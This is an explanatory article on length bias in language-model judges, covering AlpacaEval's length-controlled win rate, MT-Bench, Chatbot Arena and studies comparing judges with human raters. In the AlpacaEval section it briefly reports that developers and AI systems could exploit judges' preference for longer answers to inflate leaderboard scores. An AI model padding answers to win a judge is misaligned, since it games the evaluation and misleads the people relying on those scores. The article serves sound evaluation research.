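# Length bias in language-model judges and length-controlled win rates

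## How language-model judges compare answers

A language-model judge is a language model that grades another model's work, either by choosing the better of two answers or by giving a single answer a score. Researchers adopted these judges in 2023 because most requests to AI assistants are open-ended and have no answer key, and human graders are slow and expensive. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, paid crowdworkers $242 to grade each model on 805 instructions. According to the documentation of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses a language-model judge, judging a set of the same size takes under three minutes and costs less than $10.

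Suppose a developer takes a model trained only to predict text, trains it further to act as an assistant, and has a judge compare its answers from before and after. The assistant version wins most of the comparisons. But its answers also differ in length from the old ones, and judges tend to favour the longer of two answers. The wins could therefore mean that the extra training improved the answers, or that it mostly changed their length.

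This matters beyond leaderboards because people use such scores to argue about whether an assistant's abilities come from the original training on text or from what developers do afterwards. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 scored several versions of one small model from 1 to 10. The untuned version got 2.74. Training on about 3,000 good conversations raised the score to 5.95, and training on a collection some 77 times larger raised it to 6.00. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, the small set raised the model's score only from 35.2 to 37.3, while the full collection raised it to 47.1. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a little data quickly teaches a style GPT-4 rates highly without adding much knowledge. If length is part of that style, a judge's score can overstate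 what the tuning did. It can also understate the effect of tuning when the untuned model gives longer, rambling answers.

### Base models and what developers do to them

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given a question, it writes whatever seems likely to come next, which may not be an answer. Zheng and colleagues asked LLaMA-13B, a base model from Meta, for three examples of how bond purchases by the US Federal Reserve affect daily life. It produced a numbered list that repeated "increasing the money supply" with small variations.

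Instruction tuning further trains a language model on pairs of instructions and good responses so that it answers requests. Stanford CRFM created *Alpaca* (2023) by training the smallest LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, on 52,000 such pairs that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had generated.

Preference tuning usually comes after that. It uses pairs of answers to the same instruction, each labeled with the answer a person or a judge preferred, to make preferred answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict the preferences. They then train the assistant to increase its reward, often with the PPO algorithm, and subtract a penalty from the reward when the assistant moves too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one without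 a separate reward model.

Light tuning means adapting a base model with little or no data. It can use a few worked examples in the prompt, about a thousand training examples, or simple rules that change which words the model picks. Lightly tuned models are interesting because whatever they do well must come largely from the base model.

*AlpacaFarm* compares three training stages of the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with text-davinci-003. The judge was a pool of 13 simulated annotators, created by prompting three OpenAI models in different ways. Human crowdworkers made the same comparisons.

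| Stage | Wins, simulated judges | Wins, people | Average answer, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11% | 7% | 950 |
| Instruction-tuned on 10,000 pairs | 37% | 44% | 278 |
| Then preference-tuned with PPO | 47% | 55% | about 640 to 680 |

A preference for long answers cannot explain the first jump in win rate, because the base model wrote by far the longest answers and lost nearly every time. It probably wrote so much because it had not been trained to stop. The second jump is harder to interpret because the model's answers more than doubled in length as its win rate rose by about ten points. Dubois and colleagues wrote that it was unclear to them whether preference tuning had improved qualities such as knowledge and factual accuracy.

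### One comparison, step by step

Suppose the instruction is "How long should I boil an egg?" The evaluated model writes, "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a firm one." The baseline, the fixed model that every evaluated model is compared against, gives the same two times and then adds a paragraph about cooling the egg in iced water and peeling it from the wide end.

1. A program puts the instruction and both answers into a prompt that asks which answer is better. It leaves out the names of the models and shuffles the order of the answers.
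2. The judge reads the prompt and replies with a label for one answer. In some set-ups it also explains itself.
3. The program turns the reply into a number between 0 and 1, the preference for the evaluated model. The simplest way is to write down 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A finer way is to read off how much probability the judge gave to each label before it picked one. Say it gave 0.35 to the short answer and 0.65 to the long one. The evaluated model then gets 0.35 for this instruction.
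4. The program moves on to the next instruction.

Step 1 shuffles the answers because their order affects judges' verdicts. Zheng and colleagues showed three judges pairs of very similar answers, in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases and favored whichever answer came first in 30%. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, gave the same verdict in only 24%. Shuffling evens out this bias over many instructions. Zheng and colleagues used a more cautious method: they asked the judge twice, with the order swapped, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

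The short answer may have lost because the tip about iced water in the longer one was useful, or because the judge favours longer answers. You can't tell which from the 0.35, and it counts the same in the average either way.

The main reason to trust a language-model judge is that it agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. In a study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons where neither side called a tie, and the experts agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%. This is decent evidence that judges track human opinion, but not that they ignore length, since people may also favor longer answers.

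A judge can also score each answer on its own instead of comparing two. This takes fewer judgments when there are many models, because a hundred models make 4,950 possible pairs. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline also avoids most of those judgments, since each model then needs only one set of comparisons. Zheng and colleagues expected single scores to fluctuate more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

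### The raw win rate

The raw win rate is the average of these preferences, in per cent. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, write it as

winrate(m, b) = 100 × E_x[ f(z_m, z_b, x) ]

where x is an instruction, z_m and z_b are the answers of the evaluated model m and the baseline b, f is the judge's preference for z_m, and E_x means the average over all instructions. With preferences of 0.35, 0.80 and 0.50 on three instructions, the raw win rate is 55%.

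A model compared with itself scores 50%. When two answers are identical, AlpacaEval gives half a win to each side, so every preference, and therefore the average, is 0.5. Symmetry gives the same result. If model m has a win rate of w% against model b, then b has a win rate of (100 − w)% against m. When m and b are the same model, these two rates are equal, so w is 50. Any correction to the win rate should keep this property so that readers still know what 50% means.

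A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline. The same Alpaca model scores 26.5% on the first version of AlpacaEval and 2.6% on the second, because the second version uses a much stronger baseline and a different judge.

### AlpacaEval, from development tool to leaderboard

AlpacaEval began as a way for the Stanford group to check its own progress on Alpaca and AlpacaFarm. The group wanted test instructions like those visitors typed into its public Alpaca demo, but could not publish the visitors' text for privacy reasons. So it combined 805 instructions from five public test sets, the largest being Self-Instruct (252) and the volunteer project Open Assistant (188). Most are short, everyday requests, such as a list of skills for a software engineer's LinkedIn page or the causes of the Great Depression. To check the mixture, Dubois and colleagues ran 11 systems on it and on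 200 real demo instructions. The two sets of win rates were closely correlated (r² = 0.97).

The first version of AlpacaEval used text-davinci-003 as the baseline and GPT-4 as the judge, and recorded a win or loss for each instruction. Version 2, usually written AlpacaEval 2.0, became the default on 3 January 2024. It uses GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge, which makes the baseline stronger and the judge cheaper, and it records the judge's preference as a probability instead of a win or loss. Since every model is compared with the same baseline, any bias the judge has towards its own answers lowers all the other models' scores, though perhaps not equally.

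The designers shuffled the order of answers from the start but deliberately did not adjust for length. In the *AlpacaFarm* data, people had picked the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulated judges 64%, so the judges seemed to be copying people faithfully, as intended. Answer lengths could also vary less in the early experiments, because AlpacaFarm cut answers off at 300 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and its designers asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 to keep their answers short. AlpacaEval raised the limit to 2,000 tokens.

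When AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, other developers had a reason to raise their scores on it. A judge that shares a human bias is tolerable when a research group is checking its own models, but developers competing on the score can exploit that bias, and making a model wordier is far easier than making it better. Dubois and colleagues concluded that AI systems could exploit the uncontrolled biases in ways that would probably not have worked on people. On 12 March 2024, AlpacaEval switched its default score to a length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result if both answers had the same length, and kept the raw win rate beside it.

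The AlpacaEval leaderboard was last officially updated on 27 December 2024, according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary entry by the vendor Klu, so it includes none of the leading models of 2025 or 2026.

### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced, is often used alongside AlpacaEval. It has 80 questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics, each with a follow-up. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 scores each of the 160 answers from 1 to 10 without comparing it to a baseline, so a model's result is an average score, not a win rate. LLaMA-13B averaged 2.61 and GPT-4 itself averaged 8.99.

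People judge the answers on Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*). It turns votes into ratings with the Elo and Bradley-Terry methods, in which the difference between two models' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025). The site had collected over 240,000 votes when Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) described it in *Chatbot Arena*. It is now called Arena, and Arena (2026) puts the total at more than 82 million.

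Human votes have problems too. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of models that never changed and found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. But the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024, which supports comparing answers over grading them one at a time. Dubois and colleagues call the Arena a "silver standard" and judge AlpacaEval by how well its ranking of models matches the Arena's.

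### Log-odds

One piece of mathematics is needed before anyone can take length out of a win rate. Probabilities are awkward to add to. If a model wins 95% of the time and longer answers are worth another ten points, the sum is 105%, which is nonsense. Statisticians therefore do the adding on another scale, the log-odds. For a probability p,

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

and the logistic function turns a log-odds value x back into a probability:

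logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function converts log-odds to probabilities. Log-odds of 0 give a probability of 50%, and adding 1 raises it to 73%. At 95%, where the log-odds are 2.94, adding 1 raises the probability to 98%. The same step adds 23 percentage points in the middle and only 3 near the top, and no number of steps reaches 100%. Flipping the sign of the log-odds swaps the two sides, as a win rate requires, so log-odds of −1 give 27%, the loser's share of a 73% win.

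The choice of scale changes how large a gap looks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Alpaca has a raw win rate of 2.6%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much better model, has 9.2%. The difference of 6.6 percentage points looks small. In log-odds, the two win rates are −3.62 and −2.29, a gap of 1.33, which is enough to raise a model from 50% to 79%. A claim that length control halved the gap between two models therefore depends on the scale used.

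## When a preference for longer answers is a bias

In the egg example, the judge may have been right to prefer the longer answer. A preference for longer answers is a bias only where better content does not justify it. However, researchers use "length bias" and "verbosity bias" for at least three different quantities, and a judge can be biased according to one but not another.

### Three quantities that share a name

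The simplest quantity is how often the longer answer wins. Over all pairs whose lengths differ,

raw preference = P(judge picks the longer) − 1/2

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. The longer summary won about 74% of the pairs that had a winner. When the models had to rewrite each summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won only 57%. Zarei and colleagues attributed the drop to verbosity, but shortening a summary usually removes facts too, so the judges may have been rewarding coverage.

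Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, had one small model answer each of three creative prompts 100 times. When two answers differed greatly in length, GPT-4 almost always preferred the longer one, but they pointed out that the longer answers might have been better.

A second quantity compares the judge with people on the same pairs:

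excess preference = P(judge picks the longer) − P(people pick the longer)

Only the pairs on which the judge and people disagree can show whether the judge prefers longer answers more than people do. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of human preferences between long answers to questions, GPT-4o disagreed with people on 419 pairs in a test sample. In 248 of those, or 59%, it chose the longer answer where people had chosen the shorter.

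The third quantity uses pairs in which the extra text carries nothing new:

padding preference = P(judge picks the padded answer) − 1/2

A judge that ignores padding scores zero, and one that penalizes it scores below zero. Pairs of answers that differ only in padding rarely occur naturally, so researchers construct them. Zheng and colleagues repeated items in lists. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite an answer to make it longer and then rewrite the result to make it shorter again, so that both versions were model rewrites.

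Pairs of answers that differ only in length are hard to make. In one sample pair from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the short answer lists three health benefits of exercise, and the long one adds that people might jog or cycle for at least 30 minutes a day. A judge could reasonably prefer the long answer for that added information. *AudioJudge* (2025) instead uses pairs of spoken answers with tied ratings, and all the judges favored the longer answers. But two answers can tie without having the same content, since one may be more thorough and the other clearer.

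These invented numbers show how far the three quantities can come apart. A judge and a group of people see the same 100 pairs.

| What the extra text adds | Pairs | Judge picks the longer | People pick the longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful facts | 60 | 54 | 50 |
| Nothing new | 20 | 10 | 12 |
| Errors | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| All pairs | 100 | 68 | 68 |

The judge has a raw preference of 18 points but a padding preference of zero. It picks the longer answer so often because most of the longer answers are better. If the longer answer added useful facts in 20 pairs and errors in 60, the same judge would pick the longer answer only 40 times, and the judge's raw preference would be −10 points. Raw preference depends on both the judge and the mix of pairs.

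The excess preference is also zero, though the judge and the people choose differently. The people choose longer answers slightly more often than the judge does when the extra length is padding or errors, and slightly less often when it adds useful facts, so both choose the longer answer equally often overall.

### The accuracy gap

Saito and colleagues proposed a fourth measure, which asks whether the judge makes more mistakes when the better answer is the short one:

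accuracy gap = P(judge is right | better answer is longer) − P(judge is right | better answer is shorter)

They borrowed it from research on fairness. A common test in that field is whether a decision-maker selects two groups at the same rate, but they rejected that test because length, unlike race or gender, should sometimes affect the verdict. In the table, the judge is right on 54 of the 60 pairs where the extra length adds useful facts (90%) and 16 of the 20 where it adds errors (80%), a gap of 10 points that leaves out the padded pairs. If padding makes an answer worse, the judge is right on only 26 of the 40 pairs where the shorter answer is better (65%), and the gap grows to 25 points.

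The measure also treats a difference of five words like a difference of five hundred. Saito and colleagues therefore recommend plotting accuracy against the length difference as well.

A bigger problem is that when people's choices define the better answer, a judge can show an accuracy gap without liking length more than people do. Suppose two people each pick the longer answer in 64 of 100 pairs, and agree on 66. Their 34 disagreements must split evenly, 17 each way. When the first person prefers the longer answer, the second agrees 47 times out of 64 (73%). When the first prefers the shorter, the second agrees 19 times out of 36 (53%). The second person therefore has an accuracy gap of about 21 points, even though both pick the longer answer equally often. So the 33-point gap that Saito and colleagues report for GPT-4 can't all be excess length preference. A fairer test would compute the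 same gap for a second person and measure how much larger the judge's gap is.

### Four hard cases

Suppose someone asks for a pancake recipe, and one answer lists only the ingredients while a longer one also gives the quantities and how hot the pan should be. A judge that picks the longer answer is clearly right, but its raw preference for longer answers still goes up. Its excess preference doesn't go up if people pick the same answer. The pair doesn't belong in a test of padding, because the added text is useful.

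Adding three sentences about how much families love pancakes would only pad the full recipe. A judge that prefers the padded version has the fault that the padding preference is meant to measure. The excess preference won't show this fault if people prefer the padded version too.

When a recipe is cut off before the batter reaches the pan, the longer, complete version is better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses 50 pairs in which the longer version adds no new facts and 25 in which a program has cut a full answer to about 40% of its length. A judge that goes only by length picks the longer answer in both sets, while one that goes by quality picks it only in the truncated pairs. The truncated pairs alone can't reveal a length bias, but they do show when a judge fails to notice missing content.

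Finally, suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" One answer is "Canberra", and the other is an essay that argues for Sydney. The accuracy gap covers this pair, but the padding preference again does not, because the essay contains something new, even though it is false. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) builds test pairs like this, which match a bare correct answer against a long, persuasive and wrong chain of reasoning. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), earlier researchers found that GPT-4 judges systematically preferred long answers even when the long ones were wrong and the short ones were right.

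If the essay also includes the answer Canberra and then explains how the city was chosen, none of the measures can show which answer is better. That depends on who is asking, since a student may want the essay but someone doing a crossword wants the one word.

### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to explain why longer answers win. They assume that the quality of an answer z to an instruction x, in the eyes of a judge e, has two parts:

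Q_e(z|x) ∝ D_e(z|x) + H_e(z|x)

D is desirability, the probability that the judge would accept the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, but not on length. H is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. Hu and colleagues measure it with conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the answer is given the instruction. The win rate is the share of instructions on which the evaluated model's answer has the higher Q.

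They tested each part separately on AlpacaEval. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the altered answers and also served as the judge and the baseline, so its ordinary answers score 50%.

To vary desirability, Hu and colleagues prompted the model to be biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or full of unrelated trivia, while keeping the entropy close to that of its ordinary answers. All five versions had win rates well below 50%. Prompts that asked for sound logic or relevance raised the win rate. They also pasted each ordinary answer three times in a row, which tripled its length without adding information. These copies had a win rate below 50% too, so GPT-4 Turbo passed this crude padding test. A much smaller judge, Llama 3 8B, gave the copies a far higher win rate.

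They varied information mass by asking for concise or detailed answers, without mentioning quality. The concise answers won 16% of the time and the detailed ones 66%, and the detailed answers also had higher entropy.

These experiments are good evidence that GPT-4 Turbo rewards more than the number of words. It remains an assumption that desirability and information mass simply add up. The two are also hard to vary separately, because a request to cover "all relevant aspects" may make an answer more relevant as well as longer. Entropy also counts false or useless information.

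### Matching the lengths with AdapAlpaca

Hu and colleagues' remedy, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a baseline answer of similar length. For every AlpacaEval instruction, GPT-4 Turbo writes five reference answers, of 0–200, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000 words. A program counts the words in the evaluated model's answer, picks the reference from the same range, and gives both to the judge. No regression is needed, because the two answers never differ greatly in length.

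The five sets of references also show the effect of length when nothing else in the prompt changes. Against the standard baseline answers, which average 364 words, the shortest set (146 words on average) won 21% of the time. The win rate rose to 71% for the set that averaged 708 words, then fell to 67% at 913 words. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to lower desirability, since very long answers tend to become less consistent.

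As a check on the method, 25 researchers and professionals from the tech industry also compared answers. GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers beat the standard baseline in 16% of the judge's comparisons and 11% of the people's. Against references of similar length, they won 28% with the judge and 30% with people. For the detailed answers, the win rates from the judge and from people were within about a point of each other. So people's verdicts also depended heavily on length, and against the standard baseline people were harder on short answers than the judge was.

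The matching is coarse, since even a one-word answer is compared with a reference of about 146 words. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that lengthening or shortening an answer to fit a range may change its quality.

Hu and colleagues' own case study shows a deeper problem, which is that matching the lengths of two answers can hide the fact that both are too long. The instruction is to decide whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of roughly 600 words to a shorter reference, while people preferred the reference. When the reference was of similar length, GPT-4 and the people agreed. But people had good reason to reject the 600-word answer in the first comparison, because it was absurdly long for the question. When both answers are that long, the excess no longer counts against either one. AdapAlpaca is better suited to measuring how much of a gain from preference tuning remains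 at similar lengths than to judging whether an answer is the right length. Hu and colleagues also used it to measure such gains.

### Whether rewarding information is a mistake

One view is that information mass is part of quality. A recipe with quantities, for example, is better than one without them. Common judging prompts tell the judge to consider depth and level of detail along with accuracy. On this view, a judge that follows those instructions isn't biased, and a correction that removes the reward for detail makes its verdicts worse.

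The opposite view is that judges reward the appearance of information. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, studied judges that compare answers to questions about images. One question was about the name of the park in a photograph of a park bench. The correct answer was that the name isn't visible, but the judge preferred an answer that invented one. When asked the question directly, the same model replied that the image did not reveal the name.

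Zou and colleagues split the pairs by whether people had preferred the more or the less informative answer. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's accuracy was 59 points lower in the second group. Some of that gap comes from the same arithmetic as in the example of the two people above. Given GPT-4o's overall accuracy of 66% and the 32% of pairs in the second group, a judge that chose the informative answer as often as people did would still show a gap of about 28 points. The rest arises because GPT-4o chose the informative answer more often than people did. When Zou and colleagues equalized the lengths, the gap fell only to 45 points, so a correction for length would leave much of this bias in place.

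The two views can be reconciled, because information improves an answer when it is true and the reader has a use for it. The judge in the park example had reason to value a specific answer, but it failed to check whether the answer was true. Conditional entropy doesn't distinguish true information from false, so a high information mass does not by itself show whether a long answer deserved to win.

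### How often people choose the longer answer

The best-known figures come from AlpacaEval's human annotations, in which four crowdworkers judged each of about 650 pairs of answers. According to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval* page, people picked the longer answer 64% of the time when the lengths differed by more than 30 characters. The first AlpacaEval judge picked it 68% of the time.

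A rule that always chooses the longer answer matches the majority of people on 62.2% of pairs, while a single person matches the majority of the other three on 65.7%. But the rule ranks models poorly. Its ranking of nine models had a correlation of only 0.27 with the ranking based on people's choices.

Hu and colleagues found that the preferred answers were generally longer than the rejected ones in 14 public preference datasets. Not all of these datasets record human choices, and one used answers from GPT-4 in place of the original preferred answers.

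Studies disagree about whether language-model judges like length more than people do. Saito and colleagues found that GPT-4 did, and the GPT-4o disagreements in *LFQA-HP-1M* suggest the same of GPT-4o. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), which covers several languages, judges and people both leaned slightly towards longer answers, but people did so slightly more than judges.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, went further and concluded that judges favor brevity relative to people. They used 5,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons and 2,780 single-answer ratings from another benchmark. Their model treats a judge's underlying score as

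Z_judge = β × Z_people + γ × X

where Z_people is the score people would give, and X stands for measured features such as length. A negative γ for length means that the judge values length less than people do. It was negative for all six judges on both datasets.

Part of this disagreement may be a statistical artifact. Saito and colleagues measure how the judge departs from people's choices, while Maia Polo and colleagues measure how people depart from the judge's scores. If the judge and the people like length equally but also disagree at random, whichever side is not the reference will appear to like length more. Maia Polo and colleagues' model has no term for random disagreement, so some of it can appear in the estimates as a difference in taste. They do warn, though, that their estimates describe associations and that a misspecified model is their main limitation.

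Comparing how often the judge and people pick the longer answer avoids this problem, although random errors will pull the judge's rate towards 50%. On AlpacaEval's data, people picked the longer answer 64% of the time, 14 points above an even split. The judge's rate differed from theirs by only four points.

### What to measure the judge against

A judge that favors length only as much as people do can still be biased, because people can reward length for bad reasons. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 179 participants a model's answers to quiz and exam questions, with explanations of different lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was correct, but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, had crowdworkers, experts and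 language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short.

Whether this matters depends on what the judge is for. Saito and colleagues argue that a judge replacing human annotators in preference tuning only needs to reach the same verdicts as people, whether or not longer answers are really more helpful. Bharadwaj and colleagues apply a similar standard even to padded answers, which they think a model should ideally choose about as often as people do. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that if people and judges both value a feature, removing it from the judge's scores can increase the disagreement between them.

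A developer who wants to know whether a model gives better medical advice needs a standard other than preference. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares preferences between clinical answers with separate ratings of their safety, and finds that the preferred answers were longer but did not score better on the safety-critical ratings. A judge that perfectly matched those preferences would make the same mistake. Separate standards work well where experts or an answer key can establish what is correct, but most of AlpacaEval's instructions have no such key.

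AlpacaEval's length control removes the advantage of padding, but it can also remove credit for useful detail that needs more words. Agreement with Chatbot Arena can't show whether the control overcorrects, because Arena voters may also favor length, and that preference would affect the rankings unless they are adjusted for style.

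## How strongly judges favour longer answers

Since 2023, researchers have measured length preferences in dozens of judges, and the results range from no visible preference to a very strong one. The results seem to depend about as much on the design of the test as on the judge. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear preference for padded answers in one study but picked long answers more often than people did in another.

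### The first measurements

In the paper that introduced MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues tested whether judges prefer padded answers. They took lists that answered questions, such as a list of round fruits, and lengthened them by repeating items. A judge failed if it rated the padded list above the original. According to Saito and colleagues, GPT-4 failed less than 10% of the time, while GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 failed more than 90% of the time. The test is easy because the repetition is obvious, so a judge that passes may still prefer answers with subtler padding.

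Saito and colleagues compared judges with people on HH-RLHF, a public collection of paired conversations with an AI assistant in which a person marked the more helpful conversation in each pair. GPT-4 agreed with people much less often when they had preferred the shorter text. The difference is the 33-point accuracy gap discussed earlier, not all of which is bias. GPT-3.5's gap was 43 points.

These early studies suggested that the preference depends on the task. In Saito and colleagues' creative-writing test, GPT-4's preference grew smoothly with length for two of the prompts, but for the third, a blog post comparing smartphones, its verdicts were erratic when the lengths were close. They concluded that it is hard to correct for length afterwards without knowing how length affects the preference for that prompt. They also cite Huang and colleagues' study of summaries, in which GPT-4 gave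 the shorter summaries better marks for faithfulness and coverage, mainly when it graded each summary separately.

### Padded and truncated answers

*Judging the Judges* repeats the padding test with subtler padding and newer judges, in experiments from April to June 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-priced Google model, wrote short answers to 50 questions on subjects from mathematics to creative writing. It then expanded each answer with elaboration but no new facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178, about 2.8 times as long. Five judges compared the pairs and could call a tie. The paper scores each judge as

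length score = P(judge picks the longer) − P(judge picks the shorter)

This runs from −1 to 1. If a tie counts as half a win for each answer, it is twice the padding preference defined earlier.

The same judges also compared the paper's 25 truncated pairs, in which the full answers averaged 485 words and the cut copies 182.

| Judge | Length score | Extra wins for the longer answer, of 50 pairs | Preferred the full answer to the cut one |
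|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 22 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 20 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 12 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −2 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | −6 | 100% |

With only 50 pairs, the margin of error on a length score is at most ±0.27, and narrower if the judge called many ties. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred the longer text. The result for Gemini 2.5 Flash is borderline, and six pairs are too few to conclude that Claude Sonnet 4 prefers shorter text. Still, Claude and GPT-4o reliably rewarded extra text only when the shorter answer was missing something, as a good judge should.

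The pairs are flawed because in 16 of the 50, Gemini 2.5 Flash's "expansion" was shorter than the original answer. The paper keeps those 16 pairs and counts the original as the longer answer, so a judge that picks it is not favouring padding.

One of the paper's four main claims is that every judge preferred the shorter text, but its results show that three of the five preferred the longer one. The claim appears to be left over from an earlier analysis that confused an answer's position with its length. The scores in the table use the corrected analysis.

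Length scores also depend on the judge's prompt. Those in the table come from a minimal prompt. When the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis first, GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. Another method combined this analysis with marks for five criteria, including completeness, and ran the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers. It raised GPT-4o's score to +0.28, Claude's to +0.14 and Llama's to +0.56. It also raised Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58% to 69.5%. A developer who chose a prompt by its agreement with people could therefore end up with a judge that favours padding more strongly.

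Reasoning seems more helpful when the longer answer is the worse one. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) took pairs with a known better answer from RewardBench, a collection of test cases for judges, and had another model make the worse answer wordier. Qwen 3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 73.9 out of 100 on these pairs without reasoning and 83.5 with it. But reasoning also improved its accuracy on ordinary RewardBench pairs, from 60.1% to 78.8% on difficult chat questions and from 77.1% to 96.1% on reasoning questions. The ten-point gain may come from better judgment in general. Isolating the effect on length bias would require comparing how much the added words lowered accuracy on the same pairs with and without reasoning.

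### A near-zero correlation on MT-Bench

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) concluded in *Reliability without Validity* that verbosity had become a much smaller practical concern over the past two model generations. They tested 21 judges from nine providers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 2,391 pairs of MT-Bench answers. For each judge, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, which runs from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no linear relationship. The correlations ranged from 0.0004 for MiniMax M2.7 to 0.0103 for GPT-4o-mini.

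The measure alone can't support that conclusion because, like any raw preference, it depends on which answers are longer. A fair judge will show a positive correlation if stronger models write longer answers, and a judge that favours length may show none if weaker models do. The correlation between length and people's choices on the same pairs would help separate length bias from a preference for better answers, but Norman and colleagues don't report it.

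The calculation may also be flawed, because the judges saw every pair in both orders and Norman and colleagues don't explain how they matched the verdicts with the lengths after a swap. Suppose answer A has 300 words, answer B has 100, and the judge always picks the longer one. With A first, the first answer wins and the length difference is +200. With B first, the second answer wins. If the program records that win but leaves the length difference at +200 instead of changing it to −200, the two verdicts cancel out and the correlation is zero, however strongly the judge favours longer answers.

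The reported values are small enough to make this a real possibility. Even for a judge that ignores length, a correlation over 2,391 pairs has a standard error of about 0.02, so some of the 21 values should have been well away from zero by chance, but they all lie between 0 and 0.0104. The values aren't independent, because the judges saw the same pairs, but the cancellation would produce numbers about this small. Until the coding is known, the result is weak evidence that modern judges ignore length.

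Norman and colleagues used one judging prompt and one measure of length preference, and they don't claim that the bias has disappeared for other prompts or tasks. They also switched off or limited the built-in reasoning of several models, so the results may not apply when those models reason at length.

### Judges and people on the same pairs

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compares language-model judges with people, which the correlation study does not. Its benchmark has 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, a person chose the better answer or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve language-model judges did the same, seeing each pair in both orders. The English part is especially relevant here because 100 of its 125 instructions, and the answers to them, come from AlpacaEval.

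On average, the judges favoured the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, while people favoured it in 60.2%. The table gives each judge's excess preference in percentage points, averaged over the five criteria.

| Judge | All seven languages | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +11.3 | +14.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +9.9 | +10.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +8.9 | +14.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +6.8 | +11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6.6 | +9.4 |
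| Llama 3.1 70B | +6.2 | +10.4 |
| GPT-5 | +3.7 | −4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.8 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | +2.2 | +3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.8 | +10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.9 | +5.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | −2.0 | +0.7 |

The three smallest judges, at the bottom of the table, often failed to give a usable verdict, so their figures are less reliable. In English, GPT-5 was the only judge that favoured long answers less than people did, but in Spanish it favoured them 12.4 points more than people did.

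The excess depends heavily on how much the lengths differ. For overall quality, it was −0.2 points when the lengths differed by less than 25% and +9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. Mikhailov and colleagues caution that content varies with length, so these figures don't isolate the effect of wordiness.

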